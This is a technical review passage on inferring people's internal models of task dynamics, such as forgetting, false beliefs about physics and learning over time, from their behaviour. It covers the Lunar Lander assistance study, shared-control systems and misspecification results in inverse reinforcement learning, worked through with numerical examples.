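The user moves through a T-shaped maze. They have to remember the object in a room at the bottom and go to the arm at the top that holds a matching one. At each step, each stored sighting of the object has a probability $\theta$ of disappearing from memory. If $\theta$ is 0.4, a single sighting has a 22% chance of surviving the next three steps. Staying for two more looks before leaving raises the chance of remembering the object to 37%.

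Users with different values of $\theta$ learned recognisably different strategies. With perfect memory, the user looked once and went directly to the correct arm. At $\theta = 0.4$, it stayed and looked several times. At 0.7, it set off, forgot what it had seen and went back to check. At 1, it didn't look and chose an arm at random.

To infer $\theta$ while the user is still moving, Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter. The program keeps a set of guesses for $\theta$ and, for each guess, simulates many memories the user might have. After each step, it randomly erases some sightings from every simulated memory, works out what someone with that memory would believe, and calculates how likely that person would be to take the action the user took. Memories and values of $\theta$ that make the action likely gain weight. Within 45 steps, the average error in the estimate of $\theta$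 was 90% lower than after the first step, and after 100 steps it was below 0.01. In one run where the true value was 0.4, the estimate wavered between 0.4 and 0.6 before settling on 0.4.

The test was very favourable to the method. The users were simulated and forgot exactly as the program assumed. The program was also given the maze and had already calculated the best policy for each possible $\theta$. The result shows that the inference works when the model's structure is right, but not that people forget this way.

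If the assumption is wrong, the observer can mistake forgetting for a false belief about dynamics. Suppose a user with a $\theta$ of 0.4 sees the object once and chooses an arm three steps later. There is a 22% chance that they still remember the object and are certain which arm is correct. Otherwise they are 50% confident in each arm, so their average confidence in the correct arm is 61%. A user who remembers the object perfectly but believes that the correct arm has a 20% chance of switching at each step would also be 61% confident after three steps.

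If the correct arm is worth 2 and the other 0, then under the softmax rule the forgetful user chooses correctly 58% of the time and the other user 61%. An observer who saw only these choices would need about 2,500 of them to expect odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right explanation. An observer who assumed perfect memory would conclude that the forgetful user had a false belief about the maze, and might explain that the arms never switch, which the user already knows.

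Reminding both users of the object they saw would distinguish them much faster. The forgetful user would become certain, while the other would be as unsure as before. Zhu and colleagues' simulated assistant can give such reminders or, for a larger penalty, suggest a move. It learned to leave users with good memories alone and to give direct suggestions to those with the worst memories, who would forget a reminder immediately. It did not have to consider users with false beliefs about the maze, whom a reminder would not help.

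### Internal models that change with practice

A person's rules can also change during observation. Suppose the user who ignores inertia in the navigation task gradually learns that velocity persists. At first they expect none of it to carry over, and each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap between their belief and reality. After 20 steps, they expect about 88% of the velocity to persist. Their average belief over those steps is 56%, so a program that assumes fixed dynamics might infer roughly that figure, even though the user believed it only briefly, around the eighth step.

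One solution is to fit a new model to each short stretch of data. In 36 sessions with one monkey, Golub and colleagues suddenly changed the directions in which some of its neural units pushed the cursor. At each point, they estimated the monkey's internal model from the most recent 48 trials. The inferred model moved gradually toward the new formula, and moved back when they restored the original one. These shifts also make it less likely that the model only described a preference for curved paths, since there is no obvious reason for such a preference to change with the formula.

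Before the change, the monkey's model had stayed the same even though it was partly wrong. Golub and colleagues suggest that errors were too rare to force any improvement. Inverse soft Q-learning assumes stable false beliefs of this kind.

People can also take days to learn a new structure. Török, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking the contribution of inductive bias to individualised internal models*, asked 25 people to press a key matching the place where a picture appeared on a screen. Unknown to them, every other picture followed a fixed sequence of four positions, and the positions in between were random. Since the picture determined the correct key, their choice of key revealed little about their expectations, but they responded faster to pictures they expected. Török and colleagues used these response times to infer each person's model of the sequence, without fixing in advance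 how many hidden states the model had.

On the first day, the real structure of the sequence explained none of the variation in response times. A simpler model, in which each position depends only on the one before, did as well as the flexible inferred model. People seemed to start by assuming that the last picture predicts the next, which did not help in this task. Over eight days, the real structure gradually explained more of their behaviour. One participant's model became very close to the real sequence, but another's kept the simple form throughout. An accuracy prior would therefore mislead an observer about most people on the first day, and about at least one person on the eighth.

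Török and colleagues fitted their models only to the timing of correct presses, then used them to predict when people would press the wrong key. The inferred models predicted these errors better than a model based on the real sequence. On the ninth day they introduced a new sequence, and on the tenth they alternated between the old and new ones. The model inferred on the eighth day better predicted responses to the old sequence when it returned, and the model from the ninth day better predicted responses to the new one. People had evidently learned a second model without erasing the first, so a change in someone's behaviour may mean that they have switched models rather than learned something new.

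Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, infer the process of learning itself. They describe the person's internal model by a set of numbers, $\theta^t$, which changes according to an unknown rule:

$$\theta^{t+1} = f(\theta^0,\ \text{states and actions so far})$$

The program looks for the starting beliefs $\theta^0$ and the learning rule $f$ that make the person's recorded actions most probable. A neural network can represent $f$, so the observer does not have to assume that people learn by Bayes' rule.

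This would normally be far too slow, because the person's beliefs change at every step and each change creates a new planning problem. Tian and colleagues therefore approximate the physics with linear equations and the reward with a quadratic function, so that a standard equation gives the best action for any set of beliefs. They also had a robot arm use the inferred learning rule to choose movements that would correct people's beliefs, and report that these movements could help participants learn to control the arm.

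Their method assumes that people always plan as if their current beliefs were correct, and never act just to learn. But someone new to a robot may push the joystick back and forth to see what happens. The program would treat this as an attempt to reach the goal and might infer a strange belief about the robot to explain it. Rafferty and colleagues' spaceship experiment avoided this problem by separating practice from planning.

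### Inferring mental states without labels

Most of these experiments used short, simple tasks. In their 2025 review, Rothkopf and Hayhoe wrote that researchers had not yet applied this kind of inference to long, natural activities, and that whether it would scale was an open question. One difficulty is that when a person could hold many possible beliefs, the program needs a lot of computing to work out what they would do under each one.

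Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, move much of this work into training. They train a language model to read a record of someone's actions and propose several explanations in terms of the person's goals and beliefs, each with a probability. Nobody has to label the training data with what the person was really thinking. Instead, a planning program or another language model judges how likely the recorded actions would be under each explanation. If explanation $m_i$ has probability $q_i$, the language model's training reward is

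$$\sum_i q_i\bigl[\log P(\text{actions}|m_i) + \log P(m_i)\bigr] - \sum_i q_i\log q_i.$$

The first sum favours explanations that fit the actions and are plausible to begin with. The second discourages putting nearly all the probability on one explanation too early. Suppose there are only two explanations, and one is three times as probable as the other by Bayes' rule. With both sums, the reward is highest when the model gives them probabilities of 75% and 25%, whereas without the second it would be highest when the model gives the more probable one 100%.

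Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulated household, where a helper watches someone do chores and tries to fetch what they will need. A helper using a trained model with four billion parameters reduced the time the chores took by 19.1%, by their measure. Dropping the second sum cut this figure to 5.2%, and allowing only one explanation at a time cut it to 10.3%. Removing the prior cut it only to 17.0%. Without a prior, the model could do well by proposing that the person wanted every object in the house, since almost any action fits that goal.

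Twelve people then did the chores themselves in the simulated household. The trained model gave a speed-up of 19.7%, compared with 2.6% for the same model before training. This is good evidence that a system can learn without labels to make useful guesses about people's goals. It is weaker evidence about beliefs, because the helper could succeed by inferring their goals alone.

The explanations also don't include false beliefs about what actions do. If a person mixes up two controls and keeps walking to the wrong cupboard, the model can attribute this to wanting something from that cupboard or believing that the plates are there, but not to trying to go somewhere else. More training on the same reward would fix this only if the model could include false internal dynamics in its explanations and the program that scores them could plan with those dynamics.

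## Correcting a person's control inputs: the Lunar Lander study

An observer who has inferred a person's internal dynamics can use them to make the controls behave the way the person expects. Reddy and colleagues call this internal-to-real dynamics transfer. At every step, a program reads the person's input, uses the inferred dynamics to predict the next state the person expects, and executes the action whose real effect comes closest. If $a^h$ is the person's input, the program executes

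$$a = \arg\min_{a'} \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(T_\phi(\cdot|s,a^h)\;\|\;T^{\text{real}}(\cdot|s,a')\bigr).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The formula does not include the reward, so the program can help without information about what the person wants.

Suppose someone in cell 3 of the five-cell corridor wants to reach cell 5 and has mixed up the keys. They press left, expecting to land in cell 4 with probability 0.9 and in cell 2 with probability 0.1. Each key actually works 95% of the time and otherwise moves them the opposite way. The divergence between the expected and actual outcomes is 2.38 for the left key and 0.02 for the right key, so the program executes a right press. If the person were certain that the keys were swapped, and the keys always worked, this help would cut the journey from about 100 presses to about four.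 The program would not correct slips, though. If the person pressed right by accident, it would move them left.

When the physics is deterministic and positions are continuous, the state a person expects almost never exactly matches a real one, so the divergence is infinite for every action. A program has to compare the distance between states instead. For example, the simulated user who ignores inertia might press right when the point is at 0.45 and moving right by 0.06 per step, expecting it to stop at 0.52. No key can stop it, but pressing left slows it the most, so the program presses left, as someone who understood inertia would. In Reddy and colleagues' simulation, the assisted user tended to move straight to the target.

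Matching the user's expectations one step at a time can make progress slow. When the point is at rest, all four keys produce results equally close to what this user expects. If the program breaks ties by keeping the user's key, it lets the first right press through and replaces the next one with a braking input. The point then advances by 0.01 every two steps and takes 46 steps to get from 0.30 to a target at 0.55.

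### Twelve players and nine landing sites

To test the method on people, Reddy and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The player has six possible actions. The flags can stand in nine places, and each place is a separate task. The reward gives a large bonus for landing between the flags and a large penalty for crashing or flying off the screen, and it discourages speed, tilt and moving away from the site.

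Each of the 12 participants (average age 24) had 9 to 18 practice attempts, then played 45 attempts with assistance and 45 without. Some played the assisted attempts first and others the unassisted ones, so that practice would not favour either condition. The unassisted attempts gave the program five demonstrations per landing site from each player.

Seven numbers, including engine power and game speed, control the game's physics. The program could run the game with any values for them but had no equations to adjust, so Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random sets of values and had the program estimate a probability for each set.

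Players landed successfully significantly more often with assistance ($F(1,11) = 109.58$, $p < 0.0001$) and crashed significantly less often ($F(1,11) = 126.33$, $p < 0.0001$). With only 12 players, $F$ values this large are possible only if every player crashed less often with assistance and at least 11 landed successfully more often. The lander's average speed fell by 30%.

Players also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

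| Statement | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

All these differences were significant except the one for "my actions were carried out". Players felt more strongly that the lander did what they intended, even though the program was overriding their inputs. Even with help, players on average disagreed that they had avoided crashing (last row), so the game was still hard.

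The rate of switching between actions rose from 18 to 84 a minute. Reddy and colleagues say that assistance let players switch faster and so steady the lander. But if the count includes actions that the program substituted, much of the increase came from the program's switching, not the players'.

### What a slower game can explain

The fitted model was a slower version of the game. Game speed affected the quality of the fit far more than the other six numbers did, so Reddy and colleagues also kept those six at their normal values and tried a range of speeds. Again, a slower game explained the players' actions better than the real one. They note that players seemed to underestimate gravity, and that the same actions would have been closer to optimal in a slower game.

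A slow model can also fit bad play when the player has no false belief about speed, because slowing the game makes many kinds of mistake more probable, including late reactions and carelessness. Suppose that, in the real game, choosing the wrong one of two actions for a single frame has a value 2 lower than choosing the right one. Under the softmax rule, the player makes that mistake 12% of the time. At a quarter of the speed, much less happens in one frame. If the difference in value shrinks in proportion, to 0.5, the predicted rate rises to 38%.

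The assistance may have worked for a similar reason. If gravity adds 2 units of downward speed per frame and the main engine takes away 2.5, a player who thinks the game runs at a quarter of its real speed expects coasting to add 0.5. Coasting really adds 2, while firing the engine reduces the downward speed by 0.5, which is closer to the change the player expects. A program that compared only vertical speeds would therefore fire the engine, and the lander would fall more gently whatever the player believed.

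Reddy and colleagues trained each player's assistance on earlier players' attempts. They later got the same model from the player's own attempts, so the study did not test correction tailored to the individual. The models may have matched because all twelve players shared a misconception about the game, but similar reaction times could also explain the match.

### Did the players misjudge the physics or react too late?

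Reddy and colleagues say that players' better results give confidence that the inferred dynamics are accurate. But correcting the inputs might have helped just as much if players understood the physics but could not react fast enough. A NIPS reviewer raised this possibility about the grid world, asking whether the errors there might come only from choosing under time pressure.

The strongest evidence for slow reactions comes from the same research group's *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), which simulated a "laggy" pilot for Lunar Lander. This pilot took a near-optimal pilot's actions but repeated its previous action 85% of the time. The original pilot landed successfully in 72% of attempts and crashed in 3%, while the laggy pilot succeeded in 15% and crashed in 75%. The game runs at 50 frames a second, so the laggy pilot held each choice for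 about 0.13 seconds on average. These results show that a short delay can ruin play based on good knowledge of the game, although a person might learn to allow for the lag, which the simulated pilot had not done.

The copilot in that study learned the value of each action from the game state, the player's input and the reward, without modelling the player's beliefs. It discarded actions much worse than the best one and chose whichever remaining action was closest to the player's input. Twelve people played 30 attempts with it and 30 without, in a version of the game with sturdier landing legs. The effects on success ($F(1,11) = 165.0$) and crashes ($F(1,11) = 260.0$) were again very large. The pilot and copilot together also switched actions faster than people playing alone, as one would expect if the copilot was supplying the speed.

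Other copilots also help without modelling beliefs. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) gave a copilot an extra reward for keeping a wide range of positions within the player's reach. It learned to steady and slow the lander. Twenty people landed successfully in 33% of attempts with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the extra reward. In *FlashBack*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a program to pull a pilot's actions toward those of an expert. It raised a simulated laggy pilot's success rate from 40% to 88% and cut the crash rate from 53% to 7%.

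The Lunar Lander study is good evidence that the assistance works but weak evidence about what players believed. Their middling rating of their own understanding of the physics, 4.58 out of 7, doesn't settle that question. Neither does their complaint that their intended actions were not carried out, because a thruster that fires too late feels much like one that does the wrong thing.

### A control condition that would separate them

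Slowing the game down would not tell the two explanations apart, because players would have more time to react and anyone who had wrongly believed that the lander moved slowly would now be right.

A better control condition would keep the motion at its normal speed but pause it between decisions. Every ten frames, or 0.2 seconds, the game would freeze, replay the last second at normal speed, and wait for the player to choose the action for the next ten frames. An attempt of 1,000 frames would need at most 100 choices. The experimenters would first have to check that a program with an accurate model could still land with only one choice every ten frames. At some pauses, players would also mark where they expected the lander to be one second later if nobody touched the controls. They would not be shown the answer.

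| Measurement | If players misjudge the physics | If they only react too late |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted play with pauses | Still many crashes | Far fewer crashes |
| Model fitted to that play | Still a slow game | Close to the real speed |
| Marked positions | Consistently too little movement | Close to the real positions |
| Benefit of internal-to-real transfer with pauses | Large | Small |

Each player would play with and without pauses, and with and without assistance, in varied order. Adding a condition with a copilot that does not model the player's beliefs would test whether the inferred model improves on ordinary stabilisation.

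Long pauses also give players time to think, so they would help someone who knows the physics but normally plans with a simpler version of it. This is the other possibility that Reddy and colleagues raise. Limiting some pauses to about a second would leave players enough time to react but little to plan. If players crashed with short pauses but landed with long ones, they probably lacked time to plan.

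### Why seven parameters was the limit

Reddy and colleagues put their limit for continuous tasks at seven dynamics parameters and think that more would need better regularisation. In Lunar Lander, which has seven, trying two values for each parameter would take 128 settings, more than the 100 the program had. With 20 parameters, it would take more than a million. More of those settings would also explain a player's 45 attempts about equally well, so the choice between them would depend increasingly on the prior.

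Multi-task training would not help much here, because the nine tasks differ only in where the flags stand and each rewards the same slow, upright descent. Another NIPS reviewer suggested adding a task with a different objective, such as hovering. That would test whether one set of inferred physics could explain how a person plays both tasks, and it might reveal beliefs about engine power that landing does not. The action intent prior would not help much either, because it would exclude the slower game altogether. In a single frame, a fast-moving lander travels almost the same distance whichever thruster fires, so no mixture of real actions produces the much shorter movement that a player with a slow internal model expects.

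### Current systems mostly infer the goal

Most current shared-control systems, in which a person and a program steer together, ask where the person wants to go and assume that the controls mean what they really mean. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give a common formula for combining the two commands:

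$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{AI}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ usually rises as the system becomes more confident about the goal.

*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared-control system that infers which of six known objects a person wants from their gaze and joystick movements. The robot arm takes over gradually as the uncertainty falls. Twenty people took an average of 4.4 seconds to pick up an object with this system, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two other shared-control methods. The study did not include unaided control, so it doesn't show how much the system helps.

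Other systems do not need a fixed list of goals. In Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, a language model repeatedly proposes goals, such as opening the oven, from a description of the scene. The program raises the probability of goals whose helpful movements match the person's joystick input, and starts to assist when one passes 80%. Even then, the robot's share of control is only 10%, so the person can always override it. Twelve people using the system succeeded about as often and as quickly as with direct control but spent less time steering, and 11 preferred the new system. They complained that a rival system "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

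A person who has mixed up the controls would mislead such a program, because their joystick movements would point away from what they want. Fu and colleagues' program returns full control to the person when the joystick opposes every proposed goal, which avoids a wrong correction but doesn't resolve the person's confusion. Gaze is more reliable here, since someone who has reversed left and right still looks at the object they want to pick up.

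Some systems correct individual actions without naming a goal. One version of Sun and colleagues' program infers the user's short-term intention by predicting where their input would lead. This resembles internal-to-real transfer, except that the program predicts with a model trained on real movements. If a person presses left and expects to go right, the program infers that they want to go left, while internal-to-real transfer would infer that they want to go right.

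Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, come closer to modelling false beliefs. Their program simulates people who reason about the robot to different depths. The simplest plans as if the robot contributed nothing. The program compares the observed movement with what each simulated person would do, estimates how likely each is to match the real person, and uses those probabilities to choose the robot's action. They have tested it only in simulation, and like the early work on lists of misconceptions, it can't identify behaviour that none of the simulated people represents.

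### When each approach would help

Inferring the goal works best when there are few possible goals and the true one is among them. Du and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world where a helper moves blocks that trap a person in the centre. With two candidate goals, the person always succeeded if the true goal was one of them, but only 55% of the time if it was missing. When the helper treated every cell as a possible goal, the person succeeded 50% of the time. When the helper instead increased the person's freedom to move, the person always succeeded but took more steps.

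If people understand the controls but are slow or unsteady, a stabilising copilot is the simpler choice because it needs no model of their beliefs. Measured corrections also suit slips in operating a device. Gopinath and colleagues object that internal-to-real transfer leaves no shared control, because the program issues every command. Their program for the sip-and-puff device intervenes only when it estimates with fairly high confidence that the person meant something else. It works best when it replaces the suspect command. Blocking the command made trials longer than giving no help, because people had to stop and work out what to do instead.

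Internal-to-real transfer is most useful when goals are too varied to list, the real dynamics are known, and a person consistently makes the same mistake. A program could also combine it with goal inference, using the internal dynamics to work out which goal an input serves. But the transfer helps only while the person holds the false belief. If the person in the corridor learns what the keys do and starts pressing right to go right, a program that still corrects for swapped keys will move them left.

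## What a wrong dynamics model does to inferred preferences

A program can correct someone's controls without knowing what they want, but an observer needs to know their preferences to act for them in a new situation. If the observer is wrong about the person's internal dynamics model, it will infer the wrong preferences from their actions.

Suppose a person can either take a sure reward of 0.5 or try for a prize worth 1, getting 0 if they fail. They believe they will succeed 80% of the time, but the real figure is 20%. Given this belief, trying has a soft Q-value of 0.8, so their log-odds of trying are $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$, and they try 57% of the time.

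The observer knows everything except how much the person values the prize. If the observer assumes the person knows the real odds, the inferred value $\hat{v}$ must satisfy $0.2\hat{v} - 0.5 = 0.3$. This gives $\hat{v} = 4$, which is four times the value the person actually places on the prize.

The person's choices depend on the true value multiplied by the chance they believe in. The observer divides this product by the real chance, so

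$$\hat{v} = v \times \frac{p^{\text{believed}}}{p^{\text{real}}}.$$

This error has no upper bound. If the real chance were 1%, the inferred value would be 80, and if it were 0.1%, it would be 800. Pessimism makes the inferred value too low. Someone who expects to succeed 20% of the time when the real figure is 80% seems to value the prize at only 0.25.

More data makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer. After 10,000 choices, a 95% confidence interval for the value would run from about 3.8 to 4.2. Changing the sure reward doesn't expose the mistake either, because a value of 4 still fits. Changing the real odds might expose it, because a preference that seems to change with the odds is a sign that the person has the odds wrong. For example, if the real chance rises to 60% and the person doesn't notice, they behave as before, but the inferred value drops to 1.33.

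A helper who relied on the value of 4 would only repeat the person's mistake in the original situation, trying for the prize when the sure reward is better. In a new situation, the helper could do worse than the person. If the choice were between the prize for certain and a reward of 3, the helper would take the prize, which is worth 1. The person would make that mistake only 12% of the time.

### Burger King and McDonald's

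The results of a firm's decisions depend partly on what its competitors do, so its beliefs about them are part of its internal dynamics. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2020) studied these beliefs in the early years of the British fast-food industry, when McDonald's and Burger King were choosing where to open restaurants.

Burger King was much less likely to open a restaurant in an area where it already had several, but the number of McDonald's restaurants there made almost no difference. McDonald's did respond to Burger King's restaurants. This difference is hard to explain if the chains competed for the same customers and each correctly predicted what the other would do. Either Burger King hardly minded competition from McDonald's, or it misjudged where McDonald's would be.

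An economist can mistake a firm's wrong beliefs about its rivals for a difference in its preferences. Suppose that facing a McDonald's lowers the value of a new Burger King by 2. The real chances of facing a McDonald's are 10% in one area and 90% in another, but Burger King believes they are 40% and 60%. Its log-odds of opening then differ by $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ between the two areas. An economist who assumes that Burger King knows the real chances divides 0.4 by 0.8 and concludes that facing a McDonald's lowers the value by only 0.5.

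Aguirregabiria and Magesan found evidence that Burger King had biased beliefs about what its competitor would do. Assuming unbiased beliefs made the effects of competition look substantially smaller. Their method needs a variable that affects the competitor's behaviour but does not directly affect the firm's own profit. They also had to assume that beliefs were accurate in some places, and chose the areas near the competitor's existing restaurants. If Burger King was wrong about those areas too, their corrected estimates would also be inaccurate.

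*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, a survey by Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), notes that biased beliefs are more likely in new markets and after changes in regulation. Its examples include the American telephone industry and the British electricity market after deregulation.

### Misguided demonstrations

Reddy and colleagues tested the same problem in a setting where they knew both the reward and the user's false beliefs. They reused the seven-by-seven grid and the simulated user who mixed up the four keys in the same way everywhere.

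The program had to infer a reward for every cell. Reddy and colleagues then calculated the best policy for the inferred reward and measured how much of the true reward that policy collected. They used ten random tasks, with ten random runs each.

| Method | Internal dynamics | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward inference | Assumed equal to the real dynamics | Failed to learn the reward |
| Joint estimation | Learned together with the reward | Better than random, much worse than the two-stage method |
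| Two-stage method | Learned first, on tasks with known rewards | Learned accurate rewards |

The one-step example shows why the two-stage method can work. If the observer knows that one prize is worth 1 to the person, they can infer from log-odds of 0.3 for trying that the person believes the chance of success is 80%. Suppose the person then tries for a different prize in the same way, with log-odds of 1.1. The new prize must be worth $(1.1 + 0.5)/0.8 = 2$ to them, whereas using the real chance of success would give 8.

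One of the NIPS reviewers called the comparison with standard inference unfair because the two methods make such different assumptions. The reviewer argued that people with a very wrong idea of the dynamics usually adapt their rewards to it, so a program should learn both together. The reviewer asked for a comparison with a method that does this, and the published paper includes such a method, the joint estimation in the table.

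The argument about adapting rewards is weak because someone who thinks a goal is out of reach may stop pursuing it but still want it. The soft Bellman equation already accounts for the change of plan.

The complaint about fairness is stronger. Standard inference assumes that the user knows the keys, so its failure with a user who mixes them up shows that the problem is real but is little evidence of how good the new method is. The two-stage method also has an advantage over both of the others because it learns from tasks with known rewards. Without such tasks, joint estimation can't distinguish a believed chance of 80% and a value of 1 from a believed chance of 40% and a value of 2. A fairer test would give joint estimation the same tasks and let it fit everything at once. It would probably do about as well as the two-stage method, which would mean that the known rewards matter more than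 the order of learning.

Joint estimation can also use people's ratings of a robot's behaviour instead of their own actions. In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) inferred both a person's reward and their beliefs about the robot from such ratings. In simulation and in a study where the robot's appearance misled people about what it could do, their method recovered preferences better than methods that assume accurate beliefs. Ratings can separate beliefs from preferences if they cover both risky and certain outcomes. For example, someone who rates a prize at 1 and an attempt to win it at 0.8 believes the attempt has an 80% chance of success.

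### When the dynamics are only slightly wrong

The reviewer who called the comparison unfair also asked what would happen if the internal dynamics differed only slightly from the real ones. The experiment doesn't test this, because a random scramble changes three of the four keys on average.

Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the observer has the dynamics even slightly wrong, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one. They presumed that a small error in the dynamics would still lead to similar policies, but left that question for later work.

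Skalse and Abate's next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), showed that this isn't guaranteed either. They measure the error in an inferred reward by how differently it ranks policies from the true reward. Many rewards rank all policies identically. For example, moving reward from one possible outcome of an action to another leaves the ranking unchanged if the action's average reward stays the same. They take the smallest reward in each such family, scale it to length 1, and define the distance between two rewards as half the straight-line distance between their scaled versions.

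A distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies the same way, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. The distance also limits the harm from using the wrong reward. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true long-run reward of policy $\pi$, and suppose that the inferred reward $\hat{R}$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$. Switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ then costs the person at most

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\Bigl(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\Bigr)\; d(R,\hat{R}),$$

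where $U$ is a constant for the given environment. A matching lower bound shows that if the distance is large, some switch of this kind is costly.

In the one-step example, the distance between the true value of 1 and the inferred value of 4 is 1, the maximum. Trying is really worth 0.2, less than the sure 0.5, but the observer thinks it is worth 0.8. If the person had believed in a 40% chance, the observer would have inferred a value of 2. Trying would then seem to be worth 0.4, still less than the sure 0.5, so the distance would be 0. The distance also depends on the real dynamics. If the real chance later rose to 40%, the values 1 and 2 would lead to opposite choices and the distance would be 1.

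Skalse and Abate prove that if the dynamics the person uses and the dynamics the observer assumes differ in at least one transition, no bound below 0.5 on the error can hold for every possible reward, whichever dynamics they use to measure the error. The theorem applies to any rule of choice that depends only on the average reward of each action, including the softmax rule.

They describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated rewards, but by their own formula two rewards at right angles are 0.71 apart. The threshold is better understood as the distance from any reward to one that treats all policies as equally good. An observer who always concluded that the person didn't care what happened would never be more than 0.5 from the true reward, so the theorem rules out any guarantee better than that.

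### How the proof works

Suppose a person believes that an action succeeds 80% of the time, but the real figure is 79%. They get $-20$ if it succeeds and $80$ if it fails, and every other action earns $0$. They expect the action to earn $0.8 \times (-20) + 0.2 \times 80 = 0$ on average, so they don't care whether they take it. It actually earns $0.79 \times (-20) + 0.21 \times 80 = 1$ on average.

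If the signs are reversed, so that success is worth 20 and failure $-80$, the person still thinks the action is worth 0 and behaves exactly as before, but its true value is now $-1$. The two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, so they are 1 apart. The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, and no single inferred reward can be closer than 0.5 to both.

Skalse and Abate show that a pair like this exists whenever two sets of dynamics differ. This holds for every way of measuring the distance, because the dynamics used must differ from either the person's or the observer's. If they differ from the person's, the argument above applies. If they differ from the observer's, the observer's model predicts the same behaviour for two opposite rewards.

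In another of their examples, a person moving on a grid believes the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to go right, up and right, or down and right. The reward might be 1 for each of the three results, or $-1$ for a straight step and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1, so the person tries to go right in either case. If the floor is actually dry, every step is straight, and going right earns 1 under the first reward and $-1$ under the second.

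When the distance is measured under the real dynamics, this argument doesn't depend on what the observer assumes. Even an observer who knew that the person believed in an 80% chance could not tell the two rewards apart, because the person would behave the same way under both. Learning the internal dynamics is therefore not enough to avoid the theorem's result, and the observer also has to limit which rewards are possible.

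The one-step example has such a limit, because the observer knows that failure is worth 0. That leaves one unknown number, which the observer can find by knowing the person's belief. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their results on wrong dynamics may not hold for restricted rewards. But the restriction has to allow the true reward, and it doesn't make false beliefs harmless. The inferred value of 4 in the one-step example satisfied the same restriction. Reddy and colleagues allowed rewards only for being in a cell, and standard inference still failed.

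The theorem also describes the worst case without showing how common it is. The example needs two large outcomes that almost exactly cancel out. If failure is worth 0, mistaking a 79% chance of success for 80% raises the inferred value of success by only about 1%. The ratio of the two chances matters more than the difference, so the same one-point error doubles the inferred value if the real chance is 1% and the person believes it is 2%. An error of a given size therefore distorts inferred preferences about rare events much more than those about common ones.

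*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

If the observer misjudges how carefully the person chooses, the ranking of policies stays the same, because every inferred reward is too large or too small by the same factor. But in the worst case, a wrong discount factor does as much harm as wrong dynamics.

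### Reporting a range of preferences

If several rewards fit the evidence, the observer doesn't have to choose one of them and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep the whole set of rewards that fit and choose the answer whose largest possible loss over that set is smallest:

$$x^* \in \arg\min_{x}\; \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}}\; L(R, x).$$

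Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards that fit, $x$ is the observer's answer or decision, and $L(R,x)$ is the loss from $x$ if $R$ is the true reward. The calculation also gives the worst-case loss, so the observer can tell whether the evidence is good enough to act on.

In their demonstration, a simulated person called Alice values three kinds of object on a road, and the program has to estimate how strongly she prefers always steering right to always steering left. Her true preference is 0.39 in favour of right. Six pieces of evidence, including demonstrations and comparisons, left possible answers from $-0.62$ to 1.02. The program chose the midpoint, 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82. A program that picked an arbitrary reward consistent with the evidence could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The range includes 0, so the evidence didn't show which way Alice preferred to steer.

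The same approach works in the one-step example. Suppose the observer knows only that the person's estimate of the chance is between 20% and 80%. The prize is then worth between 1 and 4 to them. Guessing the midpoint, 2.5, gives an error of at most 1.5.

For some decisions, the observer needs to know only the range of the prize's possible values. If a helper has a real chance of 60% of winning the prize for the person, trying is worth between 0.6 and 2.4, so it beats a sure 0.5 whatever the true value is. If the helper's chance is 30%, trying is worth between 0.3 and 1.2. The person could then lose up to 0.7 if the helper takes the sure reward, but at most 0.2 if the helper tries. Under Lazzati and Metelli's rule, the helper chooses the option with the smaller maximum loss, which is to try. Since the true value is 1, trying does leave the person 0.2 worse off, but the helper knew in advance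 that the loss couldn't be larger.

A range is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. In the one-step example, an observer who assumes the person's beliefs are accurate gets a range containing only 4 and calculates a worst-case error of 0.

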